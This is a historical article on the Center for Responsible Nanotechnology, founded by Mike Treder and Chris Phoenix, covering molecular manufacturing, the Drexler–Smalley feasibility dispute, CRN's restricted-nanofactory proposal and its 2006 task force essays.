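# Mike Treder, Chris Phoenix and the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology

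## Molecular manufacturing and the founding of CRN, 2002 to 2003

Mike Treder and Chris Phoenix founded the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology (CRN), a small volunteer think tank, in the United States in December 2002. It studied molecular manufacturing, a proposed technology in which computer-controlled machines would build finished products, including more manufacturing machines, by placing molecules exactly where a design specifies. Nobody had built such a system in 2002, but Treder and Phoenix thought that somebody might do so fairly soon and that almost nobody was preparing for the consequences. For about six years they wrote papers, kept a blog and recruited outside experts to work on the subject. Treder left around the end of 2008, and the work dwindled after that.

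### Drexler's idea and the arithmetic of copying

The idea came from K. Eric Drexler, an American engineer whose 1986 book *Engines of Creation* introduced nanotechnology to the general public. A nanometre is a billionth of a metre, the scale of molecules. In *Engines of Creation 2.0*, an online reissue of the book, Drexler (2023) divides technology into two styles. Bulk technology, which runs from flint tools to silicon chips, handles atoms in huge numbers at once. Molecular technology would handle them individually, with control and precision. Drexler also called this second style "nanotechnology", a choice that later caused CRN a good deal of trouble.

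The central machine in Drexler's 1986 book is the assembler. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) reprints his description of it as a box of about a million atoms with a stubby robot arm a hundred atoms long. A device behind the box reads a molecular tape, much as an old computer read punched paper, and bumps on the tape control how the arm moves and when it changes tools. Conveyors bring in molecules, and the arm presses them against an unfinished structure, where chemical reactions bond them in place. Drexler used the term "replicator" for a system that also has a tape reader, a simple computer and a few more arms, and can therefore build a second copy of everything in it, including the tape.

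Drexler estimated that a replicator's parts would contain fewer than 150 million atoms, then assumed a billion to be safe. At a million atoms a second, a replicator would copy itself in 1,000 seconds, or about seventeen minutes. These figures were guesses, but they illustrate the effect of self-copying. Because each copy also builds copies, the number of replicators doubles every 1,000 seconds. After ten hours, or thirty-six doublings, there are more than 68 billion, whereas the first replicator working alone would have built only thirty-six copies. Drexler acknowledged that the doubling would continue only while energy and raw material lasted.

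CRN focused more on nanofactories than on microscopic replicators floating in a vat. A nanofactory is a desktop machine that would make large products by molecular manufacturing and could also make more nanofactories. In *Design of a Primitive Nanofactory*, Phoenix (2003) worked out an engineering design for one. A single nanoscale fabricator cannot build anything big enough to hold, so his design puts many of them in one box and joins their tiny outputs into larger and larger blocks, a process known as convergent assembly. The paper covers power, control, product design and radiation damage to such small parts, and concludes that the factory should be able to duplicate itself. It assumes a working fabricator and leaves open how to make the first one.

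Phoenix and Treder described the next steps in an interview with the futurist Jamais Cascio, who reported their account in *Revolution in a Box* (Cascio, 2006). They said laboratory workers would use intricate techniques to build the first tiny nanofactory, which would build a bigger one, and the process would repeat many times. By the time the machine was large enough to be useful, it would already be very fast and could make phones, laptops, home appliances and even cars. Food would come much later, partly because loose water molecules would interfere with the machinery.

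A nanofactory could build another nanofactory, so capacity would grow by doubling, whereas adding a second car plant takes years and a great deal of money. CRN called this exponential manufacturing. Its founders told Cascio that a person with one nanofactory could build thousands more in a day or less, at very low cost. This claim is much more modest than Drexler's 68 billion. If each nanofactory took two hours to copy itself, twelve doublings in a day would produce 4,096.

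Most of CRN's alarm rested on the speed of this process. In an abstract for a June 2003 conference at Yale (Hughes 2003, *Papers at Transvision 2003 USA, June 27-29, Yale*), Treder wrote that the step from first assembler to first nanofactory might take only weeks, where common wisdom expected slow progress. A pseudonymous blogger, selenite0, thought the basic nanofactory could work, but only with a lot of supporting infrastructure and without the rapid duplication that Phoenix described. If so, the world would have time to adjust. No working fabricator existed, so neither side could cite a measured copying time.

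### The nanotechnology that governments were paying for

Little of this had to do with what most laboratory researchers called nanotechnology in 2003. They were working on nanoscale technologies, meaning materials, coatings and devices with very small features. The US government had a large programme for such work, the National Nanotechnology Initiative. Dawson (2006), in *NSF Centers to Study Societal Impact of Nanotechnology*, quotes a researcher who put the spending at a billion dollars a year.

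Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, later distinguished molecular manufacturing from other nanotechnology by what a technique can make. Carbon nanotubes, folded DNA and the scanning tunnelling microscope (an instrument that can image and push single atoms) all count as nanotechnology, but not as molecular manufacturing, because none of them allows programmable manufacturing of objects large enough to see. The National Academy of Engineering's *The Ethics of Nanotechnology* (2004) was harsher on both camps, describing Drexler's project as narrow in focus with a grand vision, and one rival usage of the term as a grab bag with no vision at all.

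CRN used the word "nanotechnology" in its own name, which invited this confusion. Treder (2004) defended the choice in *Accurately Describing a Technology That Does Not Yet Exist*, arguing that a short name was better than a long one and that to most people the word already meant something more exciting than stain-resistant trousers. CRN chose its terms more carefully in its papers, and in early 2003 it used "molecular nanotechnology", or MNT. By the middle of the year Treder and Phoenix had noticed that many serious researchers associated that term with robots in the bloodstream and machines that could turn anything into meat. They tried "limited molecular nanotechnology", meaning a technology that would work only with carbon structures such as diamond and graphite, but found the term too arcane for general readers. Near the end of 2003 they settled on "molecular manufacturing".

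By March 2004 the term had a definition with five tests, none of which requires Drexler's particular machinery:

- Operations are digital: each one either succeeds or produces a definite error, so that all error-free copies are identical.
- The building blocks form features between 1 and 100 nanometres in size.
- The system can make devices that help to make its other products.
- A designer can specify a product by its larger features, without new chemical research for each one.
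- Errors are rare. Treder suggested that between one in a billion and one in a trillion operations might be adequate.

Treder wrote that each of the five tests was already met by some existing technology, but that no technology met all five. The definition improved on "what Drexler described" because it gave outsiders a way to check whether molecular manufacturing had arrived. It also let CRN count advances in DNA engineering as progress towards molecular manufacturing.

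### The dispute over feasibility

CRN began during a public dispute over whether assemblers could exist. From 2001 to 2003 Drexler argued with Richard Smalley, a chemist at Rice University who had shared the 1996 Nobel Prize for discovering a football-shaped carbon molecule. Smalley opened the dispute in *Scientific American*, arguing that an assembler would have to control many atoms at once to steer a chemical reaction, and that the fingers it needed would not fit in so small a space. Atoms would also stick to the fingers. Drexler and several colleagues answered that many reactions involve only two partners, one of which can be fixed to a surface while a single tip brings the other. They pointed to the ribosome, the structure in living cells that builds proteins without either problem. In the last round, which *Chemical & Engineering News* published in December 2003, Smalley granted that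 enzymes and ribosomes do precise chemistry, but said that they do it in water and that nothing that works in water can make steel or a silicon crystal. He asked what chemistry an assembler would use instead. Drexler replied that his 1992 technical book, *Nanosystems*, relied on mechanical positioning and needed neither enzymes nor solvents. Smalley thought that most reactions forced in this way would give the wrong product, and accused Drexler's circle of having "scared our children".

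Drexler and Smalley did not change each other's minds. Probably the fairest complaint about their exchange came from Steven Edwards, who wrote in *The Nanotech Pioneers* (2006) that *Nanosystems* describes a robot arm of four million atoms without listing which atoms they are or how anyone would put them together. There was therefore no definite machine for Drexler to show or Smalley to refute.

People outside the quarrel also disagreed. In May 2003 the trade press asked two prominent figures about molecular manufacturing, and Semiconductor Digest's *Voices from the grass roots call for responsible nano policy* (2003) reported their answers. James Von Ehr, whose Texas company Zyvex was trying to develop molecularly precise manufacturing, thought it difficult but feasible, and "a decade or more away". George Whitesides, a Harvard chemist, called the claim that it could come soon "nonsense",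 and thought assemblers would be impossible for a long time and possibly forever. Even Von Ehr, a sympathetic businessman with money in the field, expected the technology later than CRN's founders, who feared it might be close. CRN wanted a government-funded study to settle the matter. Treder conceded in 2004 that influential people who disagreed with CRN's conclusions were far easier to find than ones who sympathized, and added that unpopularity did not prove the conclusions right or wrong.

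### The founders

Phoenix was the technical half of the partnership. According to a biography on the news site Nanotechnology Now, he was born on Christmas Day 1970 and skipped school recess to write programs on the library's computer. In 1988, at seventeen, he took Drexler's class "Nanotechnology and Exploratory Engineering" at Stanford University, and he followed the field from then on. He left Stanford with a master's degree in computer science in 1991 and spent six years writing embedded software, the kind that runs inside devices. He then changed careers to dyslexia correction and research on dyslexic perception. He stayed seriously involved in nanotechnology on the side, helping to moderate the online discussion group sci.nanotech and serving as a Senior Associate of the Foresight Institute, the older nanotechnology organisation that Drexler had co-founded. He was working on several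 inventions when Nanotechnology Now published its *Chris Phoenix Interview* (2001), a year before CRN was founded.

Treder took a less direct route. According to the biography in the Yale conference programme that Hughes circulated, he was a business professional with a background in managing technology and communications companies. He was born in California, studied biology at the University of Washington, and had worked as a truck driver, salesman, radio station manager, actor and vocational counsellor for parolees. By 2003 he was also well known among transhumanists, who want to use technology to take humans beyond their present biological limits. He sat on the board of the World Transhumanist Association, ran the New York Transhumanist Association and advised the Extropy Institute, another transhumanist group. In *Big Changes Afoot for the IEET in 2012*, Hughes (2011) recalls Treder as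 one of the first people to recruit him to transhumanism, in 2001.

Neither man's biography lists a post in a nanotechnology laboratory. As a result, CRN had no research programme to defend, and critics who doubted the chemistry had little reason to defer to the organisation.

Phoenix and Treder met by e-mail. Around the spring of 2002, Phoenix sent Treder his research on how quickly molecular nanotechnology might develop, and Treder replied with the subject line "Holy hell!" They founded CRN that December. When Semiconductor Digest wrote about them the following May, Phoenix lived in Arizona and Treder in New York, and they had still not met in person.

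### The launch and World Care

The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology (CRN) announced itself in a press release from New York dated 17 January 2003. CRN looked forward to a world in which nanotechnology is widely used for productive and beneficial purposes, and "effective administration of the technology" limits malicious use. As examples of what was at stake, it gave a supercomputer smaller than a grain of sand, a weapon smaller than a mosquito, and a complete factory on a kitchen counter. Treder spoke of a dream now within sight and of the nightmare of misuse.

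Phoenix said in the same release, "We see our role primarily as educational," but the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology also promised to research political, economic, military, humanitarian and technological issues and develop workable proposals. Treder acknowledged this broader role a year later, when he wrote that he and Phoenix hoped to be interested analysts and, eventually, "effective advocates". They were soon arguing for a single international development programme.

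The launch release lists Treder as president and Phoenix as director of research. The Yale programme in April lists Treder as "President" above his abstract and "Executive Director" in his biography. By June, when the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology (CRN) named its first six advisers, he was executive director, and he kept that title. Drexler, whose ideas CRN was examining, was one of the six. CRN therefore had his support, but it was also drawn into his disputes. The other advisers included Jerome Glenn, who directed a global futures research project, and the environmentalist Douglas Mulhall.

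Lisa Hopper, another of the six, was the founder and president of World Care, a relief charity in Tucson, Arizona. Both releases describe CRN as an affiliate of World Care, which held charitable status under section 501(c)(3) of the US tax code. Donors could therefore give to CRN through World Care and deduct the gift from their taxable income. Hopper's seat gave the charity a voice among CRN's advisers, but the two organisations kept their opinions separate, including on CRN's warnings about arms races.

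World Care was an odd home for a nanotechnology think tank. *Delivering Aid*, Tucson Weekly's 2012 profile of Hopper, traces the charity to 1996, when she lost her job at a radiology technology firm and used her savings to collect school supplies in her garage. Points of Light's *World Care* reports that by about 2000 the charity had grown to serve children in 210 Arizona schools while keeping usable goods out of landfill. The charity later sent disaster aid abroad.

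The reason World Care took on CRN is unknown. Neither press release gives one, and the 2012 profile does not mention CRN. Two explanations are plausible, though both are guesses. Phoenix and Hopper lived in the same state and may have known each other. Treder often talked about what cheap manufacturing could do for people who struggle to survive each day, and World Care may have shared that humanitarian hope.

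## What CRN argued and how it spread its case, 2003 to 2005

### The founding positions

Early in 2003 Treder and Phoenix published the positions that CRN was still defending five years later. Treder (2008), in *CRN at Five Years Old*, went back over the list and withdrew nothing except some confidence about dates:

- Good use of nanotechnology can benefit everyone.
- Unwise use can be very dangerous.
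- People can use nanofactories safely.
- Nobody can prevent the technology, so people need to study it carefully.
- Good use will depend on prudent policy.
- The situation is urgent, because nanofactories might arrive within a decade.

The founders expected cheap, clean, local manufacturing to speed up emergency aid and relieve pressure on the environment. They wrote that it "can" benefit everyone, not that it will, because they doubted the gains would spread fairly unless societies chose to spread them. Treder acknowledged that this was an old debate about how far the state should intervene in markets.

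The dangers drew much more attention. The best known was "grey goo", the fear that a tiny self-copying machine might escape and eat the living world to make more of itself. In early 2005 Treder and Phoenix told Rocky Rawstern, the editor of Nanotechnology Now, that such a machine would be very difficult to build and that few people would have a reason to try. Phoenix and Drexler had made the same argument in the journal *Nanotechnology* the previous August. Weapons that did not copy themselves would be easier to make, work better and attract more investment, so CRN worried most about an arms race. Rivals can usually watch each other's weapons programmes for years and respond, but a government with nanofactories could design a weapon, test it almost at once and build it in bulk. Its rivals would have little time to respond, and each side would have a reason to move first.

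CRN wanted policy in place before any of this was possible. In *Does 10% = Halfway?*, Treder (2005) estimated that understanding the risks, making policy, and designing and then creating institutions "could easily take twenty years". He thought the technology could arrive in ten or fifteen. On those figures, the institutions would come at least five years late even if work began that day. Treder conceded in 2008 that the demand was "arguably unachievable", but he kept making it because it drew attention to how disruptive the technology could be.

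CRN generally argued for a middle course between relinquishment (giving the technology up) and resignation (letting it come without controls). In *Patchwork regulation of nanotech could be grave danger, warns CRN* (2003), it called both extremes irresponsible, and Phoenix said CRN had found many areas where a "middle-of-the-road solution" was demonstrably safer. He and Treder also feared that countries would adopt a jumble of extreme rules that did more harm than the original problem.

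Audiences often asked Treder whether there was such a thing as irresponsible nanotechnology. Treder (2006), in *Irresponsible Nanotechnology*, replied by repeating CRN's definition of the responsible kind, which has five parts:

- Take effective precautions against a new arms race.
- Prevent any one nation, bloc of nations or multinational company from monopolising the technology.
- Share the benefits as widely as possible, so that no "nano-divide" opens up.
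- Adopt sensible global regulations that take account of both good and bad effects on the environment.
- Guard against severe economic disruption and the social chaos and suffering that it could cause.

These are goals, and the definition leaves open who should pursue them and how.

### Precaution and prohibition

Some campaigners wanted a moratorium on nanotechnology, and the precautionary principle was their natural argument. Treder (2003) replied in *Applying the Precautionary Principle to Nanotechnology* that people used the name for two different rules. The strict form requires inaction whenever an action might pose a risk. Under the active form, people should look for less risky alternatives and take responsibility for potential harm. He quoted the Rio Declaration, a United Nations statement on the environment, as an example of the active form. Under the declaration, a lack of full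 scientific certainty does not justify postponing cost-effective protection.

Treder rejected the strict form because almost all research carries some risk and doing nothing is risky too. He argued that if responsible people held back, the world might find no other solution to some pressing problems, less responsible people might develop the technology instead, and nobody would understand it well enough to deal with misuse.

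Much of this depends on his claim that a ban would fail. Treder pointed out that many nations had acquired nuclear capability despite non-proliferation efforts. Molecular manufacturing would also grow out of techniques that biologists, chemists and electronics engineers were developing for good reasons, so regulators would have no single activity to forbid. And no government would want a rival to develop it first. These are good arguments against a permanent worldwide ban but weaker ones against a delay, which Treder admitted might be possible. He did not consider how much a delay would help, although he later estimated that the world needed twenty years to prepare.

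He concluded that the safest option was "one—and only one" development programme, followed by widespread but restricted use of its products. He promised that CRN would publicly retract the proposal if anyone found a fundamental flaw in it.

### The restricted nanofactory

*Safe Utilization of Advanced Nanotechnology* (Phoenix and Treder, 2003) proposed regulating nanofactories separately from their products. Earlier writers had treated regulation as a single scale from a total ban to complete freedom. Phoenix and Treder argued that most products would need only ordinary safety rules, since a car made in a nanofactory was no more able to turn into grey goo than a steel one. The factory needed special restrictions because it could make anything, including another factory.

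Their system would handle a new product as follows:

1. A designer assembles it on a computer from ready-made blocks about 1,000 atoms on a side. A block of that size can hold a motor or a computer, but is too big to manipulate molecules. So long as no block contains machinery for doing chemistry, the designer cannot create a new kind of nanofactory.
2. Software checks the design for stored energy, mechanical soundness and computing power. Human reviewers examine the riskier designs, much as the US Food and Drug Administration examines medicines.
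3. The approved design goes into a global catalogue with a cryptographic signature and any special conditions. Perhaps only a doctor may order it, or the user must pay a fee, or certain countries forbid it.
4. A customer asks a nanofactory to make the product. The machine contacts a central controller for permission and reports its own condition.
5. The factory refuses any design without a valid signature. In the strictest version it also needs a constant network connection, disables itself permanently if someone cuts the line, and reports tampering so that police can arrest the culprit.

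The nanofactory would itself be an approved product, so owners could copy it freely, and each copy would carry the same restrictions. Phoenix and Treder thought this wide distribution would make the world safer, because people who could not get a nanofactory legally would want one badly enough to create a black market or support a second development project. They expected a second project to be easier and more dangerous than the first.

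The founders saw the main weakness, which was that anyone who tricked a factory into making unapproved products could have it build an unrestricted factory and hand out copies. The locks would therefore have to hold on every machine in the world, permanently. Phoenix and Treder believed that existing methods could make the controls "virtually unbreakable", and cited smart cards, digital phones and upcoming copy protection for music and films. The last was a poor example, because hackers had broken the encryption on DVDs in 1999. The network connection is also a problem, because a factory that shuts down for good when it goes offline would be of little use after an earthquake, even though emergency aid was one of the founders' reasons for distributing nanofactories.

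The proposal is also hard to reconcile with CRN's objection to monopoly. One programme would develop the factories, and a central authority would decide what they could make and could switch off any model remotely. CRN did not want a nation, a bloc or a company to have such power, which leaves some kind of international body. Phoenix and Treder left the details of how it would be run to later papers. That body would also be a monopoly, because whoever ran it would control much of the world's manufacturing.

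Open-source design would survive only in part. An inventor could give away plans for a chair or a toy robot through the catalogue. But publishing plans for an independent nanofactory is what the system exists to prevent, so governments would presumably have to make it a crime in every country, since unrestricted machines could spread from a single refuge. Such policing could become very intrusive. Treder himself had listed prohibition programmes that violate human rights among the dangers of molecular manufacturing.

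By 2008 Treder was calling worldwide restrictions one of CRN's most controversial positions. He reported that audiences almost always liked the idea of combining wide distribution with technical limits, but admitted that such a system would be "anything but easy" to design and put in place. He also acknowledged that CRN might be wrong to prefer control from above, and that looser networks of people might do better.

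### How fast a nanofactory could spread

The case for acting early depended on how soon a nanofactory would follow the first working fabricator. In his design paper of October 2003, Phoenix estimated the shortest possible gap at about 40 days, provided that every design worked the first time. Engineers would start with one fabricator and build some sixty devices in turn, each about twice as large as the one before, over 250 to 300 rounds of production. He assumed that a fabricator would take about three hours to make a block 200 nanometres across, a time he called "plausible, though not defensible".

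The finished machine would be about a metre wide, make four kilograms of product every three hours and give off roughly 200 kilowatts of heat. Phoenix calculated that it could copy itself in three or four rounds, or nine to twelve hours. At that rate one factory becomes four in a day, far fewer than the thousands that he and Treder later described to Cascio. Reaching 4,096 would take about five days, and that many factories running at full speed would use some 800 megawatts, roughly the output of a large power station. Phoenix mentioned that a faster fabricator might complete a round in fifteen minutes, but its power demand would rise at least in proportion to its speed.

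Five days is still very little time for diplomacy, so the argument for preparing early still holds after the correction. But it depends on someone being able to build the fabricator, which the design assumes. Treder noted in *Nanofactory Design Study Prompts Concern*, part of CRN's publicity, that designing and building a fabricator would take much more work, and he quoted Phoenix's view that there was "no known reason" why it could not succeed. Treder himself commented, "The factories can't run amok, but the people using them might."

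Phoenix and Treder also drew up a list of thirty essential studies for others to carry out. *Nanotechnology: Thirty Essential Studies*, an entry in MERLOT, an online catalogue of teaching materials, lists five groups: fundamental theory, possible technological capabilities, the route from a first device to a factory, what the products could do, and policy. CRN wanted researchers to work on all of them at the same time because its preliminary answers pointed to a crisis. It could not fund such a programme, though it coordinated some student research projects.

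### The EPA and the National Academy of Sciences

Treder reported in *CRN Makes Presentation to EPA* that the Science Advisory Board of the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had invited Phoenix to join a panel of experts on nanotechnology's environmental effects, and that he had appeared before the board in Washington on 11 December. The notice gives no year, but it was almost certainly 2003, because the Foresight Institute archived the notice beside an item about the public quarrel over assemblers.

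CRN received a more important invitation in February 2005, when a committee organised by the National Academy of Sciences asked it for a presentation as part of a review of the National Nanotechnology Initiative that Congress had ordered. Phoenix published a revised version the next month as *Developing Molecular Manufacturing* (2005), which set out three milestones. The first, basic molecular manufacturing, is digital control over the assembly of precise molecules, and Phoenix thought that laboratories had almost achieved it. He cited a DNA machine that could join short strands in a chosen order, and a Japanese experiment in which researchers removed and replaced single silicon atoms by mechanical force alone. The second, exponential molecular manufacturing, would begin when such tools could build more tools. The third, integrated molecular manufacturing, would combine the tools' outputs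 into large products.

Phoenix used a simple calculation to show why the tools had to be small. A scanning probe microscope weighs about two kilograms and might place ten atoms a second. At that rate, it would take about 300 million billion years to build its own weight in carbon. Phoenix's published figure is about twenty times higher because of an arithmetic error, but this doesn't affect his point. Making the tool ten times smaller in every dimension cuts its mass a thousandfold and makes it work about ten times faster, so it builds its own weight 10,000 times sooner. A tool a million times smaller would need only seconds or minutes. Phoenix would have been content with 10,000 seconds, about the time an inkjet printer takes to print its own weight in ink.

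The committee published its findings in the National Research Council's *A Matter of Size* (2006). Congress had asked only about molecular self-assembly, in which molecules arrange themselves into a pattern without a machine to place them. The committee judged this feasible for materials and for devices of moderate complexity. It then chose to consider factories that could build complex systems with molecular precision. Its members accepted that the theoretical arguments used established science, but could not judge feasibility because experimenters had not demonstrated many of the key ideas. They compared the work to Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 writings on space rockets and to then-current studies of space elevators. They concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict the speed, error rates or efficiency of such systems, or the best route to them, and recommended funding experiments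 to test the theory.

The Foresight Institute's *National Academies nanotechnology report calls for experimentation toward molecular manufacturing* presented this as encouragement. That was a reasonable reading, since the committee had taken the subject seriously and had not called it impossible. But the committee did not support CRN's timetable, and its chapter cites Drexler's work and not Phoenix's. Treder claimed more than the committee had granted when he wrote in 2008 that CRN and its allies "apparently have won the argument" over feasibility.

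Official discussion of nanotechnology's social issues barely overlapped with CRN's concerns. At a separate workshop on responsible development in March 2005, the National Research Council committee heard mostly about the toxicity of small particles, naming conventions and technical standards. The director of the government's coordinating office reported that federal agencies were spending $38.5 million on environmental, health and safety research and $42.6 million on ethical and legal issues and public communication. That June, the chemical company DuPont and the campaign group Environmental Defense were calling for a larger share of nanotechnology funding to go to safety. Treder said that 10 per cent would be "not even close" to satisfying CRN, because the money would go to nanoscale technologies and leave molecular manufacturing unstudied.

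### Treder, the blog and Wise-Nano

As executive director, Treder did much of the work of publicizing CRN. He wrote announcements, gave interviews, travelled to speak in the United States and abroad, and put out a newsletter with Phoenix. He was quick to use current news to draw attention to CRN's arguments. The warning about patchwork regulation was a response to a University of Toronto report on a possible backlash against nanotechnology. In May 2003, a day after the online magazine Spiked asked scientists what the world would have lost under the precautionary principle, Treder (2003) used *CRN Analysis Of The Precautionary Principle, As Applied To MNT* to promote the paper that CRN had written four months earlier.

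From January 2004, the founders ran a daily blog, Responsible Nanotechnology, where they posted news of CRN's activities, research findings, and comments on technical and political developments. Howard Lovy (2005), in *Blogging responsibly*, introduced it to readers of his own nanotechnology blog as the work of "two guys" whose impact far exceeded their numbers. Lovy was sympathetic, but critics also came to CRN's blog to argue.

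One of them was Richard Jones, a British physicist who thought that Drexler's programme would prove much harder than its supporters believed. In reply to a comment from Jones, Phoenix asked why life had never discovered graphite. Graphite is very strong, and chemists had made sheets of more than 200 carbon atoms in solution. If evolution had missed something so useful, perhaps biology was a poor guide to the best possible nanoscale machine. Jones answered at such length that he reposted the reply on his own blog, Soft Machines, as *If biology is so smart, how come it never invented the mobile phone?*

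Jones agreed that evolution does not solve every problem in the best way, but argued that it comes closest at the nanoscale, where almost no earlier designs constrained it and it has had the longest time to work. He added that small organisms seldom need strength above all, and usually do better with tough materials that can heal. Finally, he argued that strength depends on defects. A cell would have to make large sheets of graphite with almost no flaws, whereas a long chain molecule is much easier to make perfectly.

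This convincingly explains why cells do not use graphite. It is a weaker argument against the nanofactory, which would place each atom deliberately and so might avoid the flaws, if anyone could build it. Jones also acknowledged limits in his own side's case, writing that Smalley's best-known argument against assemblers, taken to its conclusion, would make ordinary chemistry impossible too.

CRN tried to widen this kind of discussion with a wiki, a website that any user can edit. *CRN announces the Wise-Nano project* (2004) invited researchers to ask and answer questions, write articles and find collaborators at Wise-Nano.org from October 2004. CRN hosted the site and Phoenix administered it, but the founders said it belonged to all its users. Phoenix wanted chemists and engineers to work there alongside lawyers, economists and ethicists, and warned that without well-informed policy "we will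 walk blindly off a cliff". Treder announced in *Moving closer to "real" molecular manufacturing* that Phoenix had posted a study on the wiki, "Molecular Manufacturing: What, Why and How", which proposed steps from existing laboratory techniques to general-purpose molecular manufacturing.

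## The task force, the essays and the scenarios, 2005 to 2008

### A response to the technical roadmap

For its first two and a half years CRN was mostly two people writing. In the summer of 2005 they looked for help because the Foresight Institute had joined Battelle, a large non-profit research company that manages US government laboratories, in a larger project. The two organizations planned to write a "Technology Roadmap for Productive Nanosystems", which would set out the technical steps from existing laboratory methods to molecular manufacturing. Treder (2006), in *Global Geoethical Implementation of Nanofactory Production*, expected the roadmap to take eighteen months to two years.

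Treder did not want to stop the roadmap, because he thought molecular manufacturing could save or improve millions of lives and that developing it sooner would reveal the dangers sooner. But he expected the roadmap to speed up the technology, and feared that global institutions would take longer to build than nanofactories. He and Phoenix told Rawstern in March 2006 that they had formed the CRN Task Force in response to this "well-funded" initiative, because they could not let preparation fall behind.

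CRN announced the task force on 16 August 2005. In *New Task Force to Study Nanotech Implications*, Treder (2005) named four charter members. Jerome Glenn, already a CRN adviser, directed the Millennium Project, a futures research programme at the American Council for the United Nations University. Nick Bostrom ran the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford University. David Brin was a science-fiction writer who had also written *The Transparent Society*, and Ray Kurzweil was an inventor and entrepreneur. The Society of Manufacturing Engineers and the Society of Police Futurists International also took part.

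By March 2006 the task force had more than 60 members from five continents. CRN planned to recruit more specialists in geopolitics, economics, ethics, ecology and international policy, the fields it most needed for writing recommendations.

### The plan and how far it got

Glenn agreed to help CRN run Delphi surveys. In these, the organisers question a panel of experts, show them a summary of the answers and then question them again, so that members can reconsider after seeing what others think. Glenn's programme, the Millennium Project, had recently used the method for *A Brief Overview of Potential Environmental Pollution and Health Hazards* (2005), a study for the US Army's environmental policy institute. A panel of 29, half the number CRN could draw on, answered two rounds of questions about military uses of nanotechnology up to 2025.

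Treder described the rest of the plan in 2006. Experts from many fields, not CRN, would decide which problems needed study. Separate groups would then work on policy for their own fields and compare results, asking for instance how an economic policy would affect the environment or how a military policy would affect society. They would use these comparisons to look for solutions to the whole problem. CRN would publish the recommendations and promote them to organisations that could carry them out.

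Only the first step clearly took place, as essays rather than a survey. Each author identified a concern and wrote about it independently. When Rawstern asked whether the task force had reached any conclusions, even tentative ones, Treder and Phoenix replied that the work so far had strengthened their belief that there were no simple solutions. CRN appears never to have published any Delphi results, a comparison of policies across fields, or the joint recommendations it had promised in August 2005.

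The task force changed its founders' minds about the danger of self-replicating machines, which CRN had generally played down. After arguing with some of their most knowledgeable members, Treder and Phoenix told Rawstern that it would be "premature and irresponsible" not to study the deliberate release of such machines further. They did not say who had persuaded them or how. An essay by Robert Freitas, a nanotechnology researcher on the task force, gives some idea of the worry. Freitas noted that a person could connect a nanofactory to equipment that makes its raw material out of air, and that shrinking the combination to microscopic size would be fairly easy. The resulting machine could feed and copy itself anywhere. CRN still considered war the greatest danger.

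### Twenty-two essays

CRN published the essays in *Nanotechnology Perceptions*, a small peer-reviewed journal based in Basel, in two sets of eleven on 27 March and 8 May 2006. The journal's editor-in-chief, Jeremy Ramsden, said in *New nanotechnology analysis* (2006) that it had "jumped at the chance" to print them. Kurzweil, Brin and Bostrom each wrote one, and Freitas wrote three. Two essays were about policing and crime, subjects that CRN's own papers had barely discussed.

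The authors disagreed a good deal, most obviously about money. Freitas (2006), in *Economic Impact of the Personal Nanofactory*, asked whether nanofactories in every home would make prices collapse. He assumed a machine that costs $4,400, roughly the price of a good large-screen television at the time. It would run for half of every day over ten years, making a kilogram of goods an hour. Spread over its output, the purchase price adds about ten cents a kilogram. Raw material adds seventy cents, and taxes, licences and financing add another twenty, about a dollar in all. Freitas therefore expected durable goods such as shoes and laptops to become a hundred times cheaper over twenty years, and food and other non-durables five times cheaper.

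He nevertheless concluded that overall prices would keep rising. Services made up 58 per cent of American consumer spending in 2005, and he assumed that their prices would keep rising by 4 per cent a year. Inflation would fall from 4 per cent to 1.4 per cent during the twenty years and then return to 4 per cent, by which time almost all consumer spending would go on services. The disruption would come through employment, with up to 40 per cent of workers potentially facing stagnant wages, redundancy or retraining. Governments would probably print money to support them.

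This was the most carefully quantified of the economic essays, but its result depends heavily on spreading the price cuts over twenty years. If they took only five, Freitas's figures would give a fall in average prices of about 5 per cent a year. He also assumed that owners could not copy their nanofactories, reasoning that no company would willingly sell a product that destroyed its own market. CRN's 2003 proposal, by contrast, allowed owners to copy restricted nanofactories freely, and its founders expected change to be much more abrupt than Freitas assumed.

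Burgess (2006), in *The (needed) new economics of abundance*, focused more on who would benefit than on the price index. He expected most necessities apart from food to cost almost nothing, and argued that economics, the study of allocating scarce resources, would have little to offer then. He predicted that people who already controlled production would use patents, secrecy and regulation to keep the gains, and wanted governments to require or reward broad, inexpensive licensing before those interests became entrenched.

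In *Corporate Cornucopia*, Michael Vassar (2006) thought a business would probably build the first nanofactory, since companies had produced nearly all the important new technologies of recent decades. He advised the company to keep its success secret. It could continue to spend publicly on nanofactory research for years afterwards, so that rivals would think a nanofactory was enormously expensive to develop. Meanwhile, it could sell diamonds and slightly better computers as if they were by-products of the research. It should borrow money rather than sell shares, and ensure that no employee knew enough to build a nanofactory alone. If secrecy failed, it could share the technology with a few trusted partners, partly to avoid looking like a monopoly.

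Vassar's reason was safety as well as profit. He thought uncontrolled nanofactories would bring arms races, malicious grey goo and oppressive governments, and that tight control could keep these risks manageable. But his advice contradicted CRN's definition of responsible nanotechnology, which ruled out monopoly by a company and called for the widest possible sharing of benefits. A secret programme would also have left the public no time to prepare for the job losses Vassar himself predicted. He expected 20 to 40 per cent of American jobs to be obsolete within two years of the breakthrough, whereas Freitas expected a similar upheaval to be spread over two decades.

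Don Maclurcan, a doctoral student at the University of Technology, Sydney, doubted that most people would benefit from molecular manufacturing. In *Molecular Manufacturing and the Developing World*, Maclurcan (2006) argued that the world already produced enough food for everyone but had failed to distribute it. He saw no reason to expect a more productive machine to change that. He drew his evidence from existing nanoscale technologies. Of the 62 countries with national activities in the field, 19 were developing countries, but none was among those the United Nations classes as least developed. Meanwhile, companies in rich countries were collecting broad patents. Maclurcan proposed an international conference under the United Nations around 2010, to which governments would submit papers on their capacities and plans.

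Maclurcan's argument used facts that a reader could check, which few of the other essays could do. Its weak point is the comparison between medical test kits and nanofactories. Patents can keep a test kit out of poor countries because copying the kit takes skill and equipment, but a nanofactory that makes nanofactories would be much easier to pirate. Vassar predicted that other countries and criminal organisations would ignore any patent on the machine. Whether poor countries gained would then depend largely on whether technical locks held, such as those on CRN's restricted nanofactory.

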